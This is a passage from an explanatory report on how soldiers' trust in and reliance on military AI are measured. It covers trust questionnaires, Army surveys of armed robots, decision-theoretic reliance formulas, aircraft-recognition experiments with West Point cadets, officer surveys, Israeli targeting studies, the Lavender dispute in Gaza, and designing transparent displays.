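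Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 American adults, who watched videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot. Each participant saw one work properly and the other fail. In the failures, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A statistical model that treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale fitted participants' answers badly. A model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though one of its measures of fit was still outside the recommended range. The two scores correlated at -0.70, so people who trusted a system more usually distrusted it less.

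Averaging can hide those exceptions. A soldier who gave 6 to every statement, good and bad, would score about 4.3 overall, and one who gave 2 to every statement would score about 3.7. Both scores look lukewarm, but the first soldier may have strong and conflicting views, for instance that the drone is very good at finding vehicles and that it will one day kill somebody on her own side, while the second may have no view at all.

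Distrust may not be a separate attitude from trust. McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of answers, but warn that the wording may have caused the split, because all the reverse-scored statements are negative. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports an even stronger correlation between trust and distrust, at -0.79, for a newer questionnaire. Reporting both scores takes no extra effort, so researchers may as well do it while the question is open.

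The scale has other weaknesses. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, answers to "I am familiar with the system" had the weakest correlation with the other answers, between 0.33 and 0.39. This is unsurprising, since people can know a machine well because it often breaks down. Researchers often reword the statements for a new system without checking that the new version still works. Some have also reported skewed answers, although *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, an experiment on aviation weather, found no skew in its own data.

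Twelve statements are also too many for a soldier to answer between two missions. McGrath and colleagues cut them to three, in which people rate whether they are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. The short form distinguished good systems from bad ones about as well as the full one. But it has no statement about distrust or integrity, so a researcher who used it alone could not tell whether a low score came from doubts about the machine's competence or about its purpose.

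A bigger worry is that participants in these validation studies only watched videos or read stories. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, and nobody was in danger. In every study, McGrath and colleagues found that trust scores predicted very well whether people said they would follow the system, but they acknowledge that intending to follow it is not the same as doing so. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system with how often they followed its advice, and found a correlation of only 0.425. The answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a commander with only the questionnaires would predict her soldiers' reliance rather badly.

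### The Armaments Center's survey of soldiers

General questionnaires also leave out much of what worries a soldier about an armed robot. In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and the Army's Armaments Center took on the task of developing trust measures for AI-enabled weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how they collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events:

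| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with armed drones and four-legged robots expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched live fire, handled the equipment and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles over three weeks, by day and night |
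| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or fired an armed four-legged robot (6) |

The researchers wrote their questions with advice from a major and a sergeant first class, both met through a West Point cadet. They wanted soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy", the comrade a soldier is paired with, in actions that could get someone killed. The questions covered whether the AI would stay concealed, avoid hitting friendly troops, give proper covering fire, guard a flank, and carry out an order to kill without constant supervision. Soldiers answered on five-point scales, as true or false, or in a few words of their own.

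Mezzacappa and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. Using data from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the integration event, they extracted four factors. The first concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, the second negligence or danger, and the third how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because favourable questions about trust counted negatively towards it. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed confusing questions, including some that covered two things at once.

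The sample is another reason for caution. The three events involved 67 soldiers, some of whom answered more than once, so not all the responses are independent. The soldiers were also rating different things, from armed drones to planning software. By comparison, Scharowski and colleagues wanted at least 700 responses for each combination of system and performance. The first two factors look a little like the split between trust and distrust in Jian's scale, but confirming this would take a much larger sample.

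The live-fire event was better designed to test calibration. The drone worked better for some of the three groups of soldiers than for others, so researchers could check whether those who saw it fail more often trusted it less. But the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it could adjust its sights and complete a round of practice.

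Another of the Armaments Center's questionnaires may prove more useful than the trust survey. In *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, Mezzacappa (2025) describes asking 22 soldiers what level of confidence an AI would have to report before they would act. They answered separately for a human target, a robot and a vehicle, at different stages of an attack. If a soldier answers 90%, researchers can check that answer against what the soldier later does, whereas it is hard to say what a soldier with a trust score of 5 ought to do.

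### Behaviour and bodily signals

Researchers can also watch what people do, which doesn't depend on what they are willing to say. They count how often a person agrees with the machine's advice, or how often she changes her answer after seeing it. They can also record how long she takes and whether she opens the original video before accepting the machine's label. These are measures of reliance, which can be high even when trust is low.

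Bodily signals don't depend on what a soldier will admit, and sensors can record them without interrupting her. Eye-tracking equipment can show how often an operator looks at the raw radar track instead of the software's recommendation. If she looks at the track less often over the weeks, she may have come to trust the software, or she may be busier. Heart rate and sweating are even harder to interpret, because a soldier's pulse also rises when she is under fire or carrying a heavy pack.

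Brain imaging has had some success in separating trust from distrust. Scharowski and colleagues cite work linking trust to brain areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. But researchers cannot run such scans in a moving vehicle, and a sign of fear does not show what the soldier fears. For now, bodily signals are best used alongside measures of behaviour, for example to find out whether an operator who accepted a wrong label had looked at the picture.

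### Counting good and bad reliance

Counting how often a soldier agrees with an AI does not show whether she relied on it. If both identify a lorry correctly, she has agreed with good advice, but she might have ignored the AI altogether. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe a traditional view under which a researcher would record over-reliance if both were wrong, even if the soldier would have made the same mistake alone.

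Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer first, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. They count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two figures:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the number of times a person correctly switches to the AI's answer, divided by the number of cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right.
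- **Relative self-reliance** is the number of times she correctly refuses to switch, divided by the number of cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong.

Here is an invented example, in which a soldier decides whether vehicles are hostile or friendly and disagrees with the AI 60 times:

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Switched | Kept her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 | 16 |
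| Right | Wrong | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24 divided by 40, or 0.60, and her relative self-reliance is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. Both figures matter, because anyone can get a perfect score on one of them by always switching or never switching. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with another style, but lowered relative self-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small rise in a combined score for appropriate reliance, but people overrode wrong advice only about 40% of the time.

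One can test whether someone can tell good advice from bad by comparing how often she switches in each case. The soldier switched 60% of the time when the AI was right and 25% when it was wrong, a gap of 35 points. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance 0.72, which means that participants accepted right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, a gap of only 2 points. Schemmer and colleagues read the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the quality of the advice.

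A soldier who can tell good advice from bad may still not be using the AI well. The soldier in the example ended up right in 39 of the 60 disagreements (24 good switches and 15 good refusals), but she would have been right in 40 if she had followed the AI every time. This falls short of appropriate reliance as Schemmer and colleagues define it, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone.

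Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to find out what went wrong. They define a person's reliance as the chance that she follows the AI when the two disagree, here 29 out of 60, and they separate two kinds of loss. If we assume, generously, that an ideal decision-maker could have told all 60 cases apart, she would have got all 60 correct. Had she followed the AI only 29 times, but always in the right cases, she would have got 49 correct. The soldier lost those 11 correct answers by following the AI too seldom and another 10 by following it in the wrong cases. Telling her how accurate the AI is might help with the first problem, but for the second she needs to learn which pictures it gets wrong.

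These figures have practical limits. Testers need to know the right answer and the soldier's first answer, but a system like Maven draws its yellow box before the analyst has reached her own judgment. With only 20 cases, a score of 0.75 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.89, which is too wide a range to certify anybody. A more accurate AI also requires a longer test, because it makes fewer errors. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a soldier 80%, and their errors are unrelated, testers need about 500 trials to collect 20 cases in which the soldier is right and the AI is wrong. They could plant extra errors, as Schemmer and colleagues effectively did, but then they would be testing the soldier on a less accurate AI than the one she will use.

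There is also little evidence on how professionals score. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Most of the 22 treated each decision as a one-off and did not follow people as they got used to a system.

### When a soldier should switch

Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by results alone. Someone who follows advice that is very likely to be right has made a good decision, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Judging the decision requires working out how likely the AI was to be right when the person disagreed with it.

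Take a choice between two answers, hostile or friendly, that are equally likely beforehand. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the human's, and assume that each is equally accurate with hostile and friendly targets and that their errors are independent. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the AI is right and the human wrong is *a*(1 - *h*). The chance of the reverse is *h*(1 - *a*). The chance that the AI is right, given that they disagree, is the first divided by the sum of the two:

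*a*(1 - *h*) / [*a*(1 - *h*) + *h*(1 - *a*)]

In an aircraft-recognition experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets averaged 77% correct in practice and young members of the public 52%. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the formula gives 0.161 / (0.161 + 0.231), or 0.41, for a soldier with *h* = 0.77, so she should keep her own answer. For a soldier with *h* = 0.52, it gives 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.156), or 0.68, so she should switch to the AI's answer.

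When the assumptions hold, the formula reduces to following whoever is more accurate. Schemmer and colleagues reach the same conclusion for errors that are random and impossible to spot. A soldier can do better than this rule only if some errors follow a pattern. If she knows that the software confuses tractors with missile launchers, then *a* is much lower than 0.7 whenever a tractor is around, and she should use the lower figure.

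A soldier also has to know her own accuracy. If she is right 52% of the time but believes she is right 77% of the time, she will keep her answer when she should switch to the AI's. *Knowing about knowing* (2023) found that a tutorial helped people to assess themselves and improved the reliance of those who had overrated their ability, but it may have worsened the reliance of those who had underrated theirs. Small misjudgements do little damage, however. When the soldier is right 68% of the time and the AI 70%, the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement is only 0.52, so it hardly matters whose answer she follows. Guo and colleagues therefore measure mistakes by how much they reduce performance instead of just counting them.

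### Unequal costs, rare enemies and shared errors

In combat, the two mistakes are seldom equally bad. Suppose that shooting down a friendly aircraft is three times as bad as letting a hostile one through. The less accurate soldier thinks an aircraft is friendly, but the AI classifies it as hostile. The probability that it is hostile is 0.68. The expected harm is 0.96 (0.32 × 3) if she fires and 0.68 (0.68 × 1) if she holds fire, so she should hold fire even though the AI is probably right.

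Now suppose the more accurate soldier thinks an aircraft is hostile and the AI calls it friendly. She is probably right, since the AI has only a 0.41 chance of being correct. But firing has an expected loss of 1.23, compared with 0.59 for holding fire, so she should follow the AI's advice. In both cases, accounting for the harm each error would cause reverses the earlier answer. It could also favour firing if a missed missile would kill everyone at the battery.

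If a wrongful strike is three times as bad as a missed target, a soldier should fire only if the chance that the target is hostile is above three-quarters. The same calculation can also infer the ratio from the threshold. A soldier who tells Mezzacappa that she would need 95% confidence before striking is treating a wrongful strike as 19 times as bad as a missed target, provided that the AI's stated confidence is accurate. A commander could check whether that ratio is consistent with the rules of engagement.

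Some apparent algorithm aversion may therefore be reasonable. *AI for Military Support* (2026) cites a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel who were especially averse to a targeting system's advice when collateral damage would be high, which is when a wrongful strike would do the most harm.

Hostile aircraft may also be rare, as they were for the Patriot crews in Iraq. If only one aircraft in ten is hostile, the chance that the AI is right when it says "hostile" and the less accurate soldier says "friendly" falls from 0.68 to 0.19. She should then keep her answer even if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

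The assumption of independent errors is probably the least realistic, because a soldier and an AI who look at the same blurred picture will often make the same mistake. The more accurate soldier is right 77% of the time and the AI 70%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 7% of cases and they disagree in 39%. If both are wrong in 20% of cases, they disagree in only 13%, and the chance that the AI is right when they disagree drops from 41% to 23%, which gives her even more reason to keep her answer.

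The greater danger comes when the soldier and the AI agree. If their errors are independent, an answer they share is right 89% of the time, so the AI's agreement is valuable confirmation. With the shared errors, it is right only 77% of the time, no more often than the soldier alone. She will probably still feel surer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can't reveal this problem because they leave out every case of agreement. To detect it, testers have to count how often the soldier and the AI are wrong together, and give the soldier a second source, such as another sensor, that does not fail under the same conditions.

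None of these calculations transfers easily to a language model that drafts an order. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have developed the measures mostly for tasks that have a fixed right answer and in which people either accept or reject the AI's output. A staff officer may keep half of a draft, rewrite a quarter and delete the rest. Testers could split an intelligence summary into separate factual statements and score each one, but they would still have to use their judgement to decide whether a draft order proposes a sensible plan.

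## Predicting when soldiers follow or reject machine advice

A formula can show when a soldier should follow a machine's advice, but planners also need to predict when soldiers will follow it. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without testing it, that people will approve whatever targeting software recommends. Experiments on cadets and serving personnel mostly suggest that they treat machine advice with caution. Yet press reports from the war in Gaza describe Israeli intelligence staff approving targets in about 20 seconds. The experiments and the reports may both be accurate, because the experiments left out much of what would make a person stop checking.

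### An aircraft-recognition test in nine countries

The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), used civilians. In 2022, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features at least partly hidden. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned whether the advice was right.

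Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overrate it. They scored each person's background in AI from a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. With AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They concluded that complete beginners are somewhat averse to AI, people who know a little over-rely on it, and people who know a lot come closer to the right balance.

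The upper end of that curve is based on few people. Only 25 of some 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1. Background also predicts individual behavior poorly. The statistical model that includes background, age, education and several other factors fits the data less than 1% better than a model with no predictors.

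A bigger difficulty is that switching is not the same as automation bias. The advice was right about half the time, so many switches corrected a mistake. The fall in switching from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people resisted more bad advice, or that they ignored more good advice. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence in their appendix. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. These people could not have used their knowledge of AI to identify the wrong recommendations, because the errors were random. Those with more AI background may have compared the picture with the guide more carefully.

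People switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and nearly two points more often when the AI was described as well tested. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% of those who got none right. When the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, people switched about 24% of the time regardless of how they had done in practice. Describing the AI as well tested made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, so publishing good test results may have the least effect on the soldiers whose distrust a commander most wants to change.

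### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed it for very little course credit. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Officers who value speed might rely on the machine, but training in weapons and high-stakes decisions might make them harder to mislead.

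| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| General trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, although their general trust in AI was almost the same. The percentages look low partly because the totals include rounds with correct advice. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only rounds with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

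The figures for aversion are much less useful, because they must include many rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice, and write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they report a total of 516 rounds, which is nearly every easier round with an AI adviser. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, 1,180 in all, and the AI was the adviser in four of the nine conditions, or about 524 rounds.

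The AI's advice would have been correct in about 258 of those 516 rounds. If cadets were as accurate as they had been during practice, their first answer was wrong in about 59 of the 258, and even if they had guessed every time, it would have been wrong in about 129. Yet Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion. In most of these, the cadet probably gave the right answer, saw the AI agree and kept it. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports disagreements separately, so the near-identical percentages can't show that cadets and the public were equally averse to AI, or that aversion is more common than automation bias.

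The finding on wrong advice is more robust. With only two possible answers, a person can switch to a wrong recommendation only if their first answer was right. The cadets' first answers were probably right more often, so they had more chances to be misled, yet they switched to wrong recommendations less often.

The comparison can't establish why they did so, because people weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point and the two groups differed in much besides their education. Skill alone gave the cadets a good reason to keep their answers. If a person is right 77% of the time and the advice is right only half the time, then by the switching formula the AI has a 23% chance of being right when they disagree. For someone who is right 52% of the time, that chance is 48%, so a member of the public who switched lost almost no accuracy on average.

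Kahn and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores. But five rounds give only a rough measure of skill, because a cadet whose true accuracy is 77% would get three or fewer right about a third of the time. Some of the difference in skill could therefore remain after the adjustment.

Kahn and colleagues favour military education and exposure to AI as the explanation. Their model gives little support to the role of exposure, because AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once they had controlled for the other differences. The three years between the surveys also matter, because ChatGPT appeared in that time and the cadets had probably seen more machine errors than the people surveyed in 2022. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas young members of the public agreed. That could reflect West Point's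 teaching, the later survey date, or the comparison group being drawn from nine countries.

Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates what the experiment showed, because the researchers did not train anyone. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

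Cadets also responded to what they read about the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, but it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a person (6.1%). The public switched about equally often whatever the description. (The summary tables in the paper give overall rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.)

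They interpret the cadets' response as better calibration. In the experiment, however, advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others, so the cadets had matched their reliance to a description that did not predict accuracy. Relying on such descriptions is sensible in an army that reports its test results honestly. But the Patriot crews of 2003 also believed what the Army taught them about their system, and soldiers who take such statements seriously may be most at risk when the statements are wrong.

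### What officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers to imagine a large war with many deaths, whereas nobody could die in the aircraft test. In October 2023, nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the forces draw their generals and admirals, took part in a conjoint experiment. In this design, participants judge several invented versions of something while the researcher varies its features at random to estimate the effect of each one. Each officer rated nine AI technologies that differed in nine ways, including precision, autonomy, regulation and the number of civilians killed. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

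Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had a far larger effect. Trust was 0.31 lower for a system with the highest death toll in the survey than for one that killed at most two civilians, a difference of more than a full step on the original five-point scale. Knowing that China or Russia used the same technology made no clear difference, which is a little surprising because people often justify military AI as part of a race with rivals.

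Some of these answers may reflect moral approval more than trust. Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. An AI that kills a thousand civilians may be working as its makers promised, and an officer can still give it a low rating because using it would be wrong. One respondent wrote of weighing the "ratio of civilian casualties to US soldiers saved", which sounds like a judgement about an operation rather than the AI's reliability. The distinction may not matter much for predicting behaviour, since an officer with moral objections might also refuse the machine's advice. But better test results would reassure only officers who doubted that the AI worked.

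Lushenko repeated the survey the next month with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. This is consistent with the West Point result, because cadets could trust AI more than senior officers do and still be harder to mislead than civilians of their own age, with whom Kahn and colleagues compared them.

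The surveys also don't show that officers would refuse to use what they distrust. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss this gap between trust and use, and Lushenko says that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". Both surveys sampled people who were available and willing, so neither sample represents the American forces. But the preference for keeping a person involved also appears in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, where Finnish staff officers surveyed in 2023 and 2025 strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks on that condition.

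### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to a real targeting decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel mentioned earlier. They reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting, and ran two experiments. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, leaves open whether people defer to AI because it seems objective or prefer human analysts because an AI cannot be held to account.

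Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers. According to Shereshevsky, this gap was clearest for strikes with high collateral damage and disappeared when participants had more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on one study.

The caution is justified because the experiment compared two sources of advice and did not measure how often people were wrong. Suppose that 60 of 100 proposed strikes are sound and 40 are mistaken. Officers approve 90 if a human analyst proposes them and 75 if an AI does. They are warier of the AI but still approve at least 15 mistaken strikes on its advice. Officers can prefer human advice and still rely too much on both kinds. The captain of the USS Vincennes, for example, relied too much on human advice when he believed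 his own crew.

It is also unclear how much of the gap should be called algorithm aversion. Participants may have assumed that a human intelligence officer had considered things the software had not, such as whether a family had moved into the building. If so, extra information would close the gap by resolving a reasonable doubt.

### The dispute over Lavender

Israeli intelligence sources described their colleagues' behaviour very differently. Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 Magazine, *'Lavender'*, reported that the army had used an AI system of that name, with little human oversight, to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to the summary in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence. One source described normally spending about 20 seconds on a target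 before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male.

The investigation put the system's error rate at 10% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). At that rate, 1,000 of every 10,000 people marked would be errors. Checking the target's sex would catch the women among them but miss every civilian man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024). They said that they did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was a terrorist, and that their information systems were "merely tools for analysts", who had to verify each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that in both accounts, software assembles information and a person gives approval. They differ on how much analysis happens in between.

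Later reporting complicates both versions. According to an investigation carried by the NZ Herald, Lavender gave a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian was to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial. The investigation also describes a more careful procedure for targets such as tunnels and rockets, in which an analyst vetted the software's recommendations and a senior officer added those that passed to a target bank.

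Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Both explanations could be true, since a commander can accept a low score while analysts also check quickly. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* explains that the score required is at least as important as the time spent, because a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. Outsiders would need the army's own logs to learn how typical the 20 seconds were.

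Even if the reports are accurate, they are weak evidence of automation bias as psychologists usually understand it. An analyst whose superiors have approved the list in advance may think poorly of the software and still approve every name. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky measured what individuals prefer when they decide for themselves, whereas Abraham's sources described what an organisation allowed or expected.

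### Conditions that could explain both

Workload is the simplest explanation. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might find 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. One analyst reviewing those 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. At 20 seconds each, she could review 1,440. An Israeli intelligence officer, whom The Conversation quotes from an earlier press report, said that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". In the aircraft test, people relied more on advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds changed both time and visibility, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to haste. The test also involved reading only ten pictures, which is much less tiring than a night of targeting.

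A high volume of AI proposals can also hide officers' aversion to the AI. To continue Shereshevsky's illustration with invented approval rates, suppose a headquarters approves 90% of the 100 targets its analysts propose each year but only half of the 50 its software proposes each day. It would approve 90 targets a year from the analysts and more than 9,000 from the software. The AI would account for nearly all the strikes even though the officers were more sceptical of it in every decision.

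High stakes made the Israeli participants warier, but could have the opposite effect in air defence. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An officer who turns down a proposed strike chooses inaction and is usually in no immediate danger, whereas a Patriot crew that ignores a missile warning may be killed within a minute. Soldiers will therefore probably resist advice to attack when a wrong decision would harm civilians, and accept it when a wrong decision would harm them or their comrades. None of the four groups of experiments tested the second case, so the Israeli result is not evidence that missile-defence crews would be wary too.

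Orders can determine whether a soldier follows a machine's advice before the soldier has formed an opinion of it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves could cause harm without any individual bias, and they suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Their participants, like Lushenko's and the Israeli personnel, answered as individuals, with no commander waiting for a list. Orders could also cause under-reliance, for example if a unit had to confirm every alert by a second method that was usually unavailable.

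Accountability probably steers people away from the mistake they expect to be punished for. An officer has a reason to reject a computer's advice if she expects an inquiry to question why she trusted it, but a reason to accept it if she expects to be questioned for overruling correct advice. The officers in Lushenko's survey rated systems under international regulation about 0.1 higher than systems under none. Those who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted it more, though the evidence for this was weaker. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame. An officer who feels shielded has less reason to check the advice, so approval meant to make AI safer could increase over-reliance on it. This is a guess, because the survey measured attitudes and the officers faced no risk of blame.

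Repeated use is the condition that short experiments reproduce worst. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The aircraft test lasted ten rounds, and its advice was wrong about half the time. A soldier using software that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors in her first ten recommendations. By the five-hundredth, she may have checked hundreds of correct answers, and checking will feel like a waste of time. The experiments would miss the habit of accepting advice without checking it, even in people who later develop it.

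An analyst who carefully checks software's advice against the same faulty data the software used may repeat its mistake with more confidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

All these experiments also give the participant something to judge. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a screen on which an AI highlights one building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. A commander who rejects that building has exercised judgement but still relied on the software to select which buildings to consider. In the aircraft test, the researchers chose every picture, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure errors of omission. A force could therefore show appropriate scepticism on such a test and still miss every target that its software failed to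 highlight.

Survey respondents also know they are being studied. An officer who approves a strike in a questionnaire can take as long as she likes to answer conscientiously, and Lushenko notes that the survey could not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis. Press sources are biased too, because people who speak to journalists are often those most disturbed by the practice.

Researchers could narrow the gap by having trained targeting staff work several full shifts on a replica of a system like the Israeli one. They would supply hundreds of mostly correct recommendations, plant a few errors, and record whether staff opened the underlying intelligence. Half the teams would have a quota to fill, and the other half would have to sign for each approval by name. If staff stayed wary of the software throughout, fatigue and habit would be poor explanations for 20-second approvals, and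 the orders would be a more likely one.

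## Designing what the machine tells the soldier

The engineers who build targeting software decide what an analyst sees before she approves a target, though they can't change the quota she has to fill. A yellow box on its own gives her only the software's conclusion. If the screen adds a confidence figure, some of the intelligence and a second option, she has more to check but also more to persuade her. Any display will affect how often she follows the software, but a good one makes her follow it more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

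### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how much a system shows of its goals, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. Military researchers commonly use a model of it from Jessie Chen's group at the Army Research Laboratory, presented in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model starts from situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is going on around her. The psychologist Mica Endsley had divided this into perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues applied the same division to what a person needs to know about a machine.

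Suppose a robot carrying ammunition to a squad recommends a route:

| Level | What the display covers | What the sergeant sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal, current state and proposed action | A dashed line on the map, along the northern track to the squad; battery at 70% |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | The southern road is shorter, but a hill overlooks it; the northern track has cover, and its bridge can bear the robot's weight |
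| 3 | Expected result and uncertainty | Arrival in 35 to 50 minutes; an 80% chance of arriving before dark; the report on the bridge is nine hours old |

A machine's reasons help people catch an error only if they know something to check those reasons against. The sergeant heard an hour ago that a flood had carried the bridge away. At level 1, she has to notice for herself that the dashed line crosses the river. At level 2, she can see that the plan depends on the bridge, and at level 3, that the robot's information is older than hers. If she had not heard about the flood, the reasons at level 2 would have made a bad route look well thought out.

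A display does not need to include all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and the expected outcome may be enough. They also did not expect transparency in itself to increase trust, because someone who learns that a machine is unreliable should trust it less.

Uncertainty is the hardest part to display well. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from five in 100 to one in 100. Expressed as odds, the same rise is from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges or graphics over bare probabilities. They cite an air traffic experiment in which coloured bands around an aircraft's predicted path worked better than a single probability, even when the display explained the logic behind the probability. They also advise describing military outcomes as chances of success, because people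 take greater risks when thinking about losses. That may suit a supply run, but for a strike, "95% chance of success" draws attention away from the five times in 100 that it goes wrong, possibly by killing someone other than the target.

### What the tests found

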